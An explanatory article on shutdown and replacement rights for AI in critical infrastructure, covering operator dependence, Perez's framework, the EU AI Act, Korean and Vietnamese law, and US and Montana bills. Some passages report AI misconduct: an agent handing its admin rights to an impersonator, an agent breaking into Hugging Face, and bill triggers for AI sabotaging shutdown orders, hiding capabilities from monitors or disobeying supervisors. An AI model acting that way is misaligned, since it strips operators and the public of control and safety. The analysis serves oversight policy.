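# Shutdown and Replacement Rights for AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure

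## What it takes to switch off or replace an automated system

Shutdown and replacement rights are legal and contractual permissions that let an organisation halt an automated system it relies on or switch to another supplier. They matter most in critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, finance, communications and key government functions. The organisations that run these services have used automatic control for decades. Machine-learning models now do part of that work, and another company often builds and hosts them. Some laws and contracts give the operator a right to stop or replace such a system, but whether the operator can exercise that right also depends on its equipment, its staff and how long the public can go without the service.

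A hypothetical water utility serves a city of 300,000. It cleans river water and pumps it to six hilltop reservoirs, which supply the taps by gravity. Small industrial computers beside the pumps and valves carry out commands, and a supervisory system gathers their readings in a control room. Three years ago the utility bought an AI system that forecasts demand, tracks electricity prices and sends new settings to the pumps and valves every five minutes. The company that developed the AI system is the provider. The utility, which runs the water service and uses the system, is the operator (the EU's AI Act calls it the deployer). The model runs on machines that the provider rents from a cloud host.

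The utility has gone further than security agencies would like. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide to using AI in industrial control, advises operators to limit the active control that AI has over physical equipment without a human in the loop. Nine agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC).

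### Permission, means and the ability to carry on

If an AI that runs a city's water supply starts to drain a reservoir while demand is high, the shift supervisor needs permission to switch the AI off, the technical means to do it, and some way to keep the water flowing afterwards.

A utility's permission to switch off or replace an automated system comes from law or contract. A right to stop lets it halt the system or suspend its use, and a right to replace lets it leave a provider and move to another system. The technical means of halting a system quickly is usually called a kill switch, and it can be a button on the desk, a revoked password or a pulled cable. The term doesn't specify who may use the mechanism or what happens afterward. To keep the service running, the utility needs either a replacement or a fallback, which is the people, procedures or simpler equipment that can do so without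 the automated system.

Any of these can exist without the others. A utility may have a contractual right to suspend the AI at any hour but no means of doing so, because the AI is built into the pump controllers' software and only the provider can disable it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to use the purchase contract to specify when AI features can be turned off and to keep that control themselves. A supervisor may be able to disconnect the AI by pulling a network cable but lack permission, because the contract requires the provider's consent and the utility's own rules reserve the decision for a manager who is asleep. A utility may also have a trained night crew and its old control programs but be unable to use them because the AI overwrites their settings every five minutes.

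An automated system is hardest to switch off or replace when the operator has nothing to fall back on. A water utility may have full permission and a working switch, but if its reservoirs hold only nine hours of water and nobody on shift has ever planned a pumping schedule, it cannot stop or replace the system without an unacceptable loss of service. This is practical dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority and physical access but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper is about human extinction, which would require many further steps, but this step also applies to an ordinary waterworks. The paper does not treat dependence as inevitable, since independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transition procedures all make a system easier to stop.

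The physical process also limits how an automated system can be switched off. A safe state is a condition in which the process or service can remain without causing harm after the automated system stops. For a pump that is building up too much pressure, the safe state is off. A city's water supply has no lasting safe state, because people keep drawing water and low pressure can let dirt into the pipes. The utility therefore needs both a way to stop the pump and a fallback to maintain the supply. A safety instrumented system, made of independent sensors, logic and valves or breakers, trips the pump when pressure crosses a limit, whatever the AI commands. In some plants, even this shutdown must follow a fixed order. The fallback then takes over, such as float switches that start a pump when a reservoir runs low, with a crew to watch them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research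 Priorities* (2025) lists the same difficulty for off-switches in general, since another system has to take over a critical task such as driving.

### Halting, suspending, reverting and replacing

"Switching off" can mean several things. Halting a system stops it running. Suspending its use means not acting on its output for a time. For example, a utility might disconnect the AI from the valves, while the model may continue to serve the provider's other customers or produce recommendations that the utility's staff compare with their own. Reverting puts an earlier version back into service, which is the natural remedy if a recent update caused the trouble. Replacing moves the function to a different system, usually from a different provider.

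Halting an automated system can take seconds, while replacing it can take a year, and the right to take one of these actions does not provide the ability to take another. Reverting to an earlier version works only if that version still exists. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) notes that a programmer can keep using an old software library, but every request to a hosted AI model fails once the provider retires it. None of these actions undoes damage already done, such as a drained reservoir.

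### Who holds a switch

Several parties can stop the utility's system, but they differ in how much of it they can stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the research centre CSET, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a shutdown mechanism, and notes that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), identifies six places at which someone can interrupt an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software tools with little human involvement. The table applies his list to the utility.

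| Where the stop takes place | Who usually controls it | What the stop leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Provider | Settings already sent still take effect |
| The link from the control program to pumps and valves | Operator | The program may retry or use another route |
| The server that runs the control program | Operator or cloud host | The program can start again elsewhere |
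| The servers that run the model | Provider | The control program keeps running, with commands already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover who acquires chips, not whether they run |
| The electricity supply | Power company or data centre | Logs may be lost; valves stay where the last command left them |

A regulator seldom controls any of these directly. It gives an order and a company carries it out, so a public power to stop a system depends on a switch that a private party maintains. It is often unsettled whether the operator or the provider controls that switch. The trade publication IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer shuts off AI inside business software.

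It matters who switches the system off, because some switches affect more services than others. The operator's switch disconnects one waterworks, while the provider's may disconnect every waterworks that uses the model. A cloud host that cuts power to a whole building may also shut down systems used by hospitals and shops unrelated to the incident. Ji and colleagues propose that, before ordering a stop, officials establish where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive mechanism that will halt it, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that the stop worked. An operator could usefully write down the same answers in advance.

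### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping an automated system sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty is institutional. Any arrangement for stopping a system has to answer four questions, and he gives each a technical name.

Perez's "technical affordances" cover where a system can be stopped, how quickly, and what harm stopping it may cause. For the utility, this means knowing that it can cut the link to the valves in seconds, and that the eastern district will lose pressure soon afterwards unless a pump starts.

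"Interruption authority" defines who may stop an automated system, under what conditions, and whose objections that person may override. It also has to include an identity check, because a shutdown control that anyone can use is a weakness in a water system. Perez cites a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

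"Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that would justify switching off or replacing a system. A utility could set a threshold in advance, such as a reservoir falling below 40 per cent, or leave the decision to judgment. A clear rule does not guarantee that people will act on it. Perez notes that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to go around.

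Perez uses "epistemic standing" to mean the right to have one's observations taken seriously when people are deciding whether to stop a system. The supervisor sees the water level falling, the provider's engineers know how the model behaves, and residents notice that their showers have become weak. If only the provider's account can justify a stop, the supervisor and residents may wait a long time for one.

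An escalator has a red stop button that anyone may press, the hazard is visible, and no expertise is needed. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man later died. With AI agents, responsibility is split across organisations. The one with legal authority may lack the technical capacity to act, and the one that first sees the danger may have neither. Airlines do not build their aircraft, but they employ engineers who can challenge the manufacturer. Perez observes that a company that deploys an AI model, by contrast, cannot inspect it and relies on what the provider reports. Nothing stopped most of the recorded incidents he coded, which gives the concern some empirical support.

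The framework deals better with the permission and means to stop a system than with keeping services running. Its four questions consider loss of service only as a possible harm of stopping, so a utility could answer all four well and still run out of water. Perez addresses continuity separately. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and capacity takes days to return. He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a defined minimum of service during an AI interruption. He found no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI instruments he surveyed.

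### How an operator becomes dependent

Practical dependence seldom results from one decision. It builds up by several routes, most of which look like sensible economies at the time.

People lose skills they do not use, so the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its human operators are to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates it for current systems. Research reviewed in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) shows that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation, for example, keep their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. The utility's crew will probably lose the knowledge of which valve to turn long before the physical skill of turning it.

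Field evidence for AI is weaker than the aviation findings. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known study, in which experienced doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths during unassisted colonoscopies fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI assistance became routine. Critics replied that the study followed only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Skills also do not return by themselves once a system is removed. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an organisation that withdraws an AI system may still lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human decisions.

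Equipment is also lost. After the AI has run the pumps for two years, the utility scraps the old control panel because it takes up space and its maintenance contract costs money. Later it scraps the spare telephone lines to the pumping stations. Working routines change too. Frimpong notes that checklists and decision steps designed around an AI system tend to stay in place after its removal. The utility could then have a shift plan with too few people to run anything by hand.

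Replacing a model can also mean rewriting the software built around it. Kim examined thousands of changes that programmers made to open-source applications when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. In 94 per cent of them, the programmers had to edit the source code because it contained the model's name. The median number of added lines was 6 for simple applications and 693 for those that used a fine-tuned model, one given further training for a particular task, because that training does not carry over to a new base model. Lines of code understate the work, since instructions written for one model may suit another badly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) explains that a company has to adapt its instructions to each candidate model before it can judge the candidate fairly. A utility would also have to test the effect on pipes and pressure.

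Organizations can overcome these obstacles. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. However, Lindy had a strong financial reason to switch and did not have to maintain a water supply while doing so.

An operator's data can make it hard to change providers even when the software does not. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) lists sources of lock-in that earlier research on cloud computing identified, including provider-specific interfaces, limited portability and services that do not work together. Industrial sites also have proprietary protocols and old machines without standard data formats. If only the provider's software can read the utility's three years of pump records, a competitor has to start without them.

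Sometimes there is effectively no competing supplier. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a small set of companies supplies the large models on which many products depend, and the cost of retraining models, rebuilding workflows and retraining staff may deter even well-resourced customers from leaving. Two products with different names may also run on the same underlying model, in which case a utility gains little by buying one as a backup for the other. In Kim's data, only 8 per cent of the changes that named a new model went to a different provider, although another 16 per cent added a second provider alongside the first.

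Finally, a contract or service can end before its successor is ready. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Kim estimates that 82 per cent of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. That figure overstates outages, because human reviewers classed only 40 per cent of the late changes they checked as repairs to a working product. Late moves were less common when notice was longer. They made up 89 per cent of moves from Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13 per cent of moves from an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice.

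The remedy is an exit plan, a documented and tested plan for moving a function away from a provider without interrupting service. Sixty days' notice might be enough to change a line of code, but if the utility's engineers want to watch a new controller through a dry summer and a winter of burst pipes before they let it operate the valves, they have to start well before any notice arrives.

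## Stop and suspension duties in the EU AI Act, compared with Korea and Vietnam

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop function and requires the organisations that use them to suspend them when they become dangerous. The Act classes few AI systems in infrastructure as high-risk. Neither duty applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the start from August 2026 to December 2027. Korea and Vietnam go further in one respect by letting public agencies demand that a running system be halted.

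### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Its second point covers systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, controlling road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heat or power. It does not cover a power company's billing software, even if the company relies on it heavily, because that software is not a safety component.

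A safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers property or people's health and safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this definition so that a part now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The preamble leaves it to the provider to determine that purpose, and excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

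The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system as high-risk in this category only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or damage. Software that only informs, supports or optimises does not qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, says the organisation using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large water company and fall outside this category at a small one. An operator need not tell the provider that it has been designated, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

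The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on each side of the line.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; forecasting grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals; warning of likely outages |
| Water | Pressure sensing; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
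| Gas | No example given | Predicting when a pipeline will need maintenance |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. Anomaly detection on a power grid falls inside the category when it supports decisions about critical functions. Another example on the same page falls outside because a human operator checks the anomalies and the tool only adds information to the decision, though a human could be checking them in both cases. The Commission also excludes the imbalance forecast for lack of a direct link to the harm, while accepting that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. This seems inconsistent with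 the second half of the legal definition, which requires only that a failure endanger people or property.

The water utility's AI from the previous section could be classified either way. Its provider sells it to forecast demand and save electricity, which sounds like optimisation. But the AI also sends settings to pumps and valves, much as the traffic-light system changes signals, and a bad setting can drain a reservoir. The classification would depend heavily on how the provider describes the product.

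The category may also miss the systems that operators would find hardest to stop. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The bridge detector, which the Commission compares to an emergency button, fits this description well. A controller that a grid company needs to run its network is a poor match, but it may still qualify, because the traffic-light example suggests that the Commission does not read the recital strictly.

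The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May, and they still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported a consultation until 23 July and a plan to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The guidelines are not law, but the compliance firm Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from them, so a company that classifies a system differently will need its reasons on file.

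### A faulty grid-balancing system

Suppose that in 2029 a national electricity grid company, a designated critical entity, uses an AI system to balance supply and demand, which must match from second to second. The frequency of the current drops when demand exceeds supply, so the system monitors it and sends commands to batteries and power stations to raise or lower their output. The provider first sold the system in 2028 as protection against overloads that could damage equipment and injure people, so it counts as a safety component. After a software update, the system misreads the output of several wind farms and starts charging the batteries when the grid is already short of power.

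The provider's first duty applies before the sale. Under Article 14 (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page), the provider must supply a system that the grid company's staff can interrupt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The staff must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an individual output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider may build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, or identify measures for the operator to put in place.

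As Perez points out, the Act does not define a safe state. The definition matters a great deal on a grid. If the stop button only blocks new orders, the batteries keep charging under the last order they received. A better design would return each battery to a simple local rule, such as discharging whenever the frequency drops. But a provider could argue that the first design also complies, because the AI itself has stopped safely.

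Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and the provider must assess those measures in the technical documentation it draws up before sale. The dispatchers in the control room should therefore learn from the provider's manual how to stop the system. Perez thinks these documents do only a little to make the stop function work in practice. The provider writes them before anyone has used the system, and the only technical measures the provisions name are those that help people interpret its output.

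According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the grid company must use and monitor the system as instructed and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to consider that using the system in line with its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

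A dispatcher who sees the frequency falling while the batteries charge has a reason to suspend the system under Article 26(5). She presses the stop, and the company keeps the system out of use and sends the required notices. Because suspension is a duty, the company may not keep the system running to save money. The duty presumably also protects the company if a provider invokes a contract term to forbid the suspension. That would make it one of the strongest rights to stop a system that an operator can have.

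If the fault has already caused a serious incident, the company must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends after six hours may be serious without being irreversible, though an injury during it could still qualify as a serious incident. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority within fifteen days, or within ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. If the grid company cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the company instead.

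Article 20 then requires the provider to fix the fault or to withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell its distributors and customers. Withdrawal keeps further copies off the market but leaves the grid company's installed system running. Recall can mean returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider that disables the product remotely may also switch it off at other grid companies, including any that skipped the faulty update.

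These duties can pass to another company. Article 25 would make the grid company the provider if it had substantially modified the system or put its own name on it. The original developer might still run the model on its own servers, but it would only have to cooperate, share information and give reasonable technical access. Perez notes that the Act requires this help mainly for the paperwork that shows compliance, so the duty to correct the system may pass to a company that is less able to stop it.

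If an AI system breaks the EU AI Act's rules, Article 79 lets the market surveillance authority require the company responsible to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of no more than fifteen working days and must impose restrictions itself only if the company fails to act. Article 82 covers systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous, for which the authority must require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing CE marking, which is the label declaring that a product complies. The authority can act against a system that is already running the grid because the definition of recall includes disabling it.

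Under Article 93, the Commission can separately require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a large model on which other companies build products. If the balancing system depended on such a model, the grid company could lose access to the model even if no authority had examined the balancing system.

### What the Act leaves to the operator

No public authority may press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Perez counts four parties with some power to halt a system under the Act: the person overseeing it, the operator, the provider and the authority, which is the only public one. This limit hardly matters for the wind-farm fault, since a grid can fail within minutes and no official would know the control room well enough to intervene. It matters more for a slow danger, such as a system that wears out transformers over several months while the grid company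 insists that nothing is wrong.

The operator first decides whether to suspend the system. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the party that must act also decides whether the conditions for acting are met. A grid company has reasons to hesitate, since suspension may mean paying for reserve power and reporting itself to a regulator. Its judgment also depends partly on the provider's instructions. If the manual does not mention that the system can misread wind farms, the dispatchers may assume the strange orders are a response to something they cannot see. The Act ties routine monitoring to the instructions but accepts any reason for concern as grounds to suspend, which gives the dispatchers some room to act on problems the manual leaves out.

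Perez also finds that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. Each company notifies the next, and its duty ends once that company knows. Article 26 also has no rule on when a suspended system may return to service, so the grid company and the provider have to agree on that unless an authority steps in.

The largest gap for operators that depend on an AI system is that these articles do not require them to be able to work without it. The duty to suspend has no exception for essential services. Article 26(3) preserves an operator's other legal obligations, but only in relation to the duties to follow the instructions and assign overseers. A grid company that has let its dispatchers go would have to either breach the Act by running a system it believes to be dangerous or suspend the system with nobody able to balance the grid by hand. These articles also do not help operators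 move to another supplier, which separate EU rules cover for banks and cloud customers.

### Sector rules and technical standards

There is a reasonable case for keeping such details out of the Act. The same articles apply to software that screens job applicants, which can safely stop at any moment, and to software that balances a grid, where a sudden stop can be dangerous. A single definition of a safe state would be either useless or dangerous for one of them. Grid engineers and their regulators also already know what a control room needs.

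The EU often splits duties between the AI Act and other laws. A bank meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive already requires, in general terms, that designated entities plan for continuity and recovery. They must also report incidents that disrupt essential services, according to a note on the legal site Mondaq. A grid company could therefore have a duty to keep the power on, even though the AI Act does not mention one.

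This argument is stronger for the stop function than for continuity. A technical standard can specify how a stop button behaves and what state it leaves the batteries in, because those are properties of the product, but it cannot make a grid company keep three trained dispatchers on the night shift. A regulator could read the Directive's continuity duty as requiring such staffing, but the duty is worded in general terms.

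The AI Act has one indirect route to requiring a manual fallback. A provider may list oversight measures for the operator in its instructions, which the operator must follow. If a provider wrote "keep a staffed manual balancing desk" into its manual, the grid company could be legally required to keep one. Few providers are likely to include such an instruction, because customers would learn that the product saves less labour than they had hoped.

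The harmonised standards are late. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Digital Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It does not report separately on standards for human oversight, which includes the stop function, but a provider designing a stop function in mid-2026 apparently still had no finished standard to follow.

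### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for Annex III systems, which include those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on a further extension. The authorities' powers under Articles 82 and 83 took effect in August 2026, well before most of the duties they are meant to enforce.

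The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this rule by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit in November 2027 may keep selling the same design in 2029 without the stop function that Article 14 requires. McCann FitzGerald reports an exception for systems used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

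The exemption could last a long time in infrastructure, where operators keep equipment for decades. But AI software changes more often than electrical transformers do, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. If a product from 2026 had received the faulty update to the balancing system, the grid company's lawyers would first have to work out whether the update itself had brought the product under the Act.

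### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's provision, Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, is older than the AI Act. It lists emergency shutdown among the minimum protection measures that the Minister of Science and ICT may announce. The head of any central government agency may then require a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

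In the grid example, an energy ministry could tell the grid company directly to shut down the balancing system, which no European authority can do as quickly. The company might object that a sudden halt would black out hospitals. "Good cause" seems broad enough to allow that argument, but the dispute would have to be settled during the emergency.

Korea's weakness is that the Minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so a company might receive a binding request to activate a function its system does not have. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every central agency and none has staff or procedures for using it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. It lets the Minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties after an investigation, but it mentions emergency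 shutdown only in a provision that funds research on how to implement it.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must correct, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the competent authority. State agencies may also require a temporary suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail in its duties. Perez considers this the most complete division of stopping duties in any national law he examined.

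For the grid company, the main limitation of Vietnam's Article 12 is that it applies only once a serious incident occurs, so it may offer little help while the frequency is still falling and nothing has yet gone wrong. The European duty to suspend begins earlier, as soon as the operator has reason to expect a risk. Vietnam does have a risk-based rule for older systems, which have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority may ask for a system to be suspended or shut down if it poses a risk of serious harm.

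### Perez's survey of forty instruments

The EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws are unusual in having binding provisions on halting AI systems. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, an executive order, international agreements, technical standards and AI companies' safety policies. He looked for three kinds of binding provision: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the ability to halt. Only seven instruments contained any of them: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law, the two Korean acts, California's AI Transparency Act and two sets of Chinese rules, one for generative AI and one for AI that imitates human interaction.

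Only the EU AI Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four restrict a service or permission to use a system. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The Chinese rules let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct illegal content, which has little relevance to physical infrastructure such as pumps and power lines.

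Perez found that no instrument in force, including the three stronger laws, covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors or the electricity supply. These are three of the six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent. No instrument provides for halting a system at several places at once or sets the order in which to do it. The bills now before the US Congress and the British Parliament would add public powers.

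Thirteen of the forty laws are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would change the result from seven in forty to seven in twenty-eight. Perez also excluded laws that regulate older activities in which AI is now used, such as vehicle codes. One excluded law, in Texas, requires the state to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation when the vehicle is unsafe to operate. The survey is therefore good evidence that laws written for AI seldom deal with stopping it, but it was not designed to measure the rules that already govern power stations, chemical plants and stock exchanges.

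## Shutdown bills in Montana, the US Congress and the UK Parliament

A 2025 Montana bill would have required infrastructure operators to be able to work without their AI systems, which the EU AI Act does not require, but the state legislature removed that requirement before the bill became law. Bills in the US Congress and an amendment in the UK Parliament have since focused on AI developers and data centres, and most of them would let a government minister order a shutdown or suspension. The main effect of such an order on an operator that relies on an AI model would be the loss of a service it buys.

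### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, put the operator's duty into a bill meant mainly to limit regulation. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats owning and using computers as part of the constitutional rights to property and free expression. State and local governments may restrict such ownership and use only if they can show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), a newsletter article on state AI laws, notes that this is the highest standard of review in American constitutional law and that governments find it very difficult to meet.

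One section placed duties on organisations that let AI control a critical infrastructure facility. Montana law lists 22 categories of such facilities, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. The table compares the section as Zolnikov introduced it with the version the governor signed on 16 April 2025.

| Subject | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No requirement |
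| Disruption | The operator must consider, as appropriate, what a full shutdown may disrupt | No requirement |
| Working without the AI | The operator must have a fallback and a plan that let it keep running the facility, and must test and review them | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback; annual review | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework; the operator writes it after deployment |
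| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls the facility in whole or in part | Only those that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |

The water utility from the first section, which could not keep the water flowing without its AI, would have violated the bill as introduced. To comply, it would have had to train a crew, keep enough equipment for them to work with, and test the backup plan. The phrase "a reasonable amount of time" is vague, but it could have allowed a waterworks several hours and a power grid a few seconds.

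Under the enacted text, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the same utility could install the AI, let its experienced staff go and then write a policy. The policy must consider guidance from a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the utility doesn't have to follow it. The section sets no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. Neither version names an agency to check compliance or sets a penalty for failing to comply, so compliance with even the original duty might have depended on operators' goodwill.

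The scope of the enacted section is also uncertain. MultiState points out that the act never defines "consequential decision". The act excludes AI that performs "a narrow procedural task", and a provider could try to describe sending pump settings as such a task.

It is unclear who wanted the change. The Montana Legislature's second printed version of the bill replaces the old wording without attributing the amendment to anyone, and MultiState gives no reason for it. Zolnikov told a reporter that most states were regulating AI out of "fear-mongering" and being unfair to business. That view is consistent with supporting a weaker duty, but an earlier version of his own bill contained the stronger one.

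The amendment also changed the bill's examples of compelling government interests. One example in the introduced bill was ensuring that people could shut down an AI system running critical infrastructure and take back control. The Montana Legislature's final text replaces this with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. If a state agency later required private power companies to keep a manual fallback, and a company challenged the rule as a restriction on computing, the agency could no longer cite the shutdown example. It could still argue that a reliable electricity supply is a compelling interest, because the list is not exhaustive.

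MultiState found two other "right to compute" measures in April 2025. Arizona's new law only stops local governments from restricting the computing power people use at home, so it contains neither version of Montana's duty. New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment had made less progress.

### Human approval in California's SB 833

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025) deals more with approving an AI system's actions than with being able to operate without the system. As amended in March 2025, Senator McNerney's bill would require state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to monitor their AI systems in real time, and to review and approve every plan or action before the AI carries it out. The agencies would also assess their systems each year, and the state's technology department would train the people who oversee them.

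A city water utility is not a state agency, so the bill would not apply to it. If it did, a person would have to approve new pump settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Reviewing the settings might preserve some knowledge of how the pumps work, but a tired reviewer could easily start approving everything.

The bill exempts an existing automated decision system that is critical to state infrastructure if human oversight would cause an immediate pause and destabilise the system. The exemption is sensible when the law takes effect, since a sudden pause could cause the harm that oversight is meant to prevent. But it also excuses agencies from approving the actions of the systems they depend on most, and it sets no deadline for reducing that dependence.

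### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would place its duties on large AI companies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

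The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for instance as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would update these definitions annually. The current definitions exclude the water utility and probably the firm that sold it the pump controller, but they could include the developer of a large model that the controller runs on.

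A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running a model to answer requests), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes:

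- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down, or interference with one;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example is disobeying an instruction in a critical infrastructure setting.

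These triggers suit some infrastructure failures better than others. The faulty grid-balancing system in the previous section misreads its data but has no goal of its own, so DHS might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage before it could act. A pump controller that keeps a reservoir low to save electricity, against its supervisor's instruction, might meet a trigger before anyone loses water. Any order must be proportionate to the incident, so DHS would have good reason in the second case to suspend one account and leave the model running for other users.

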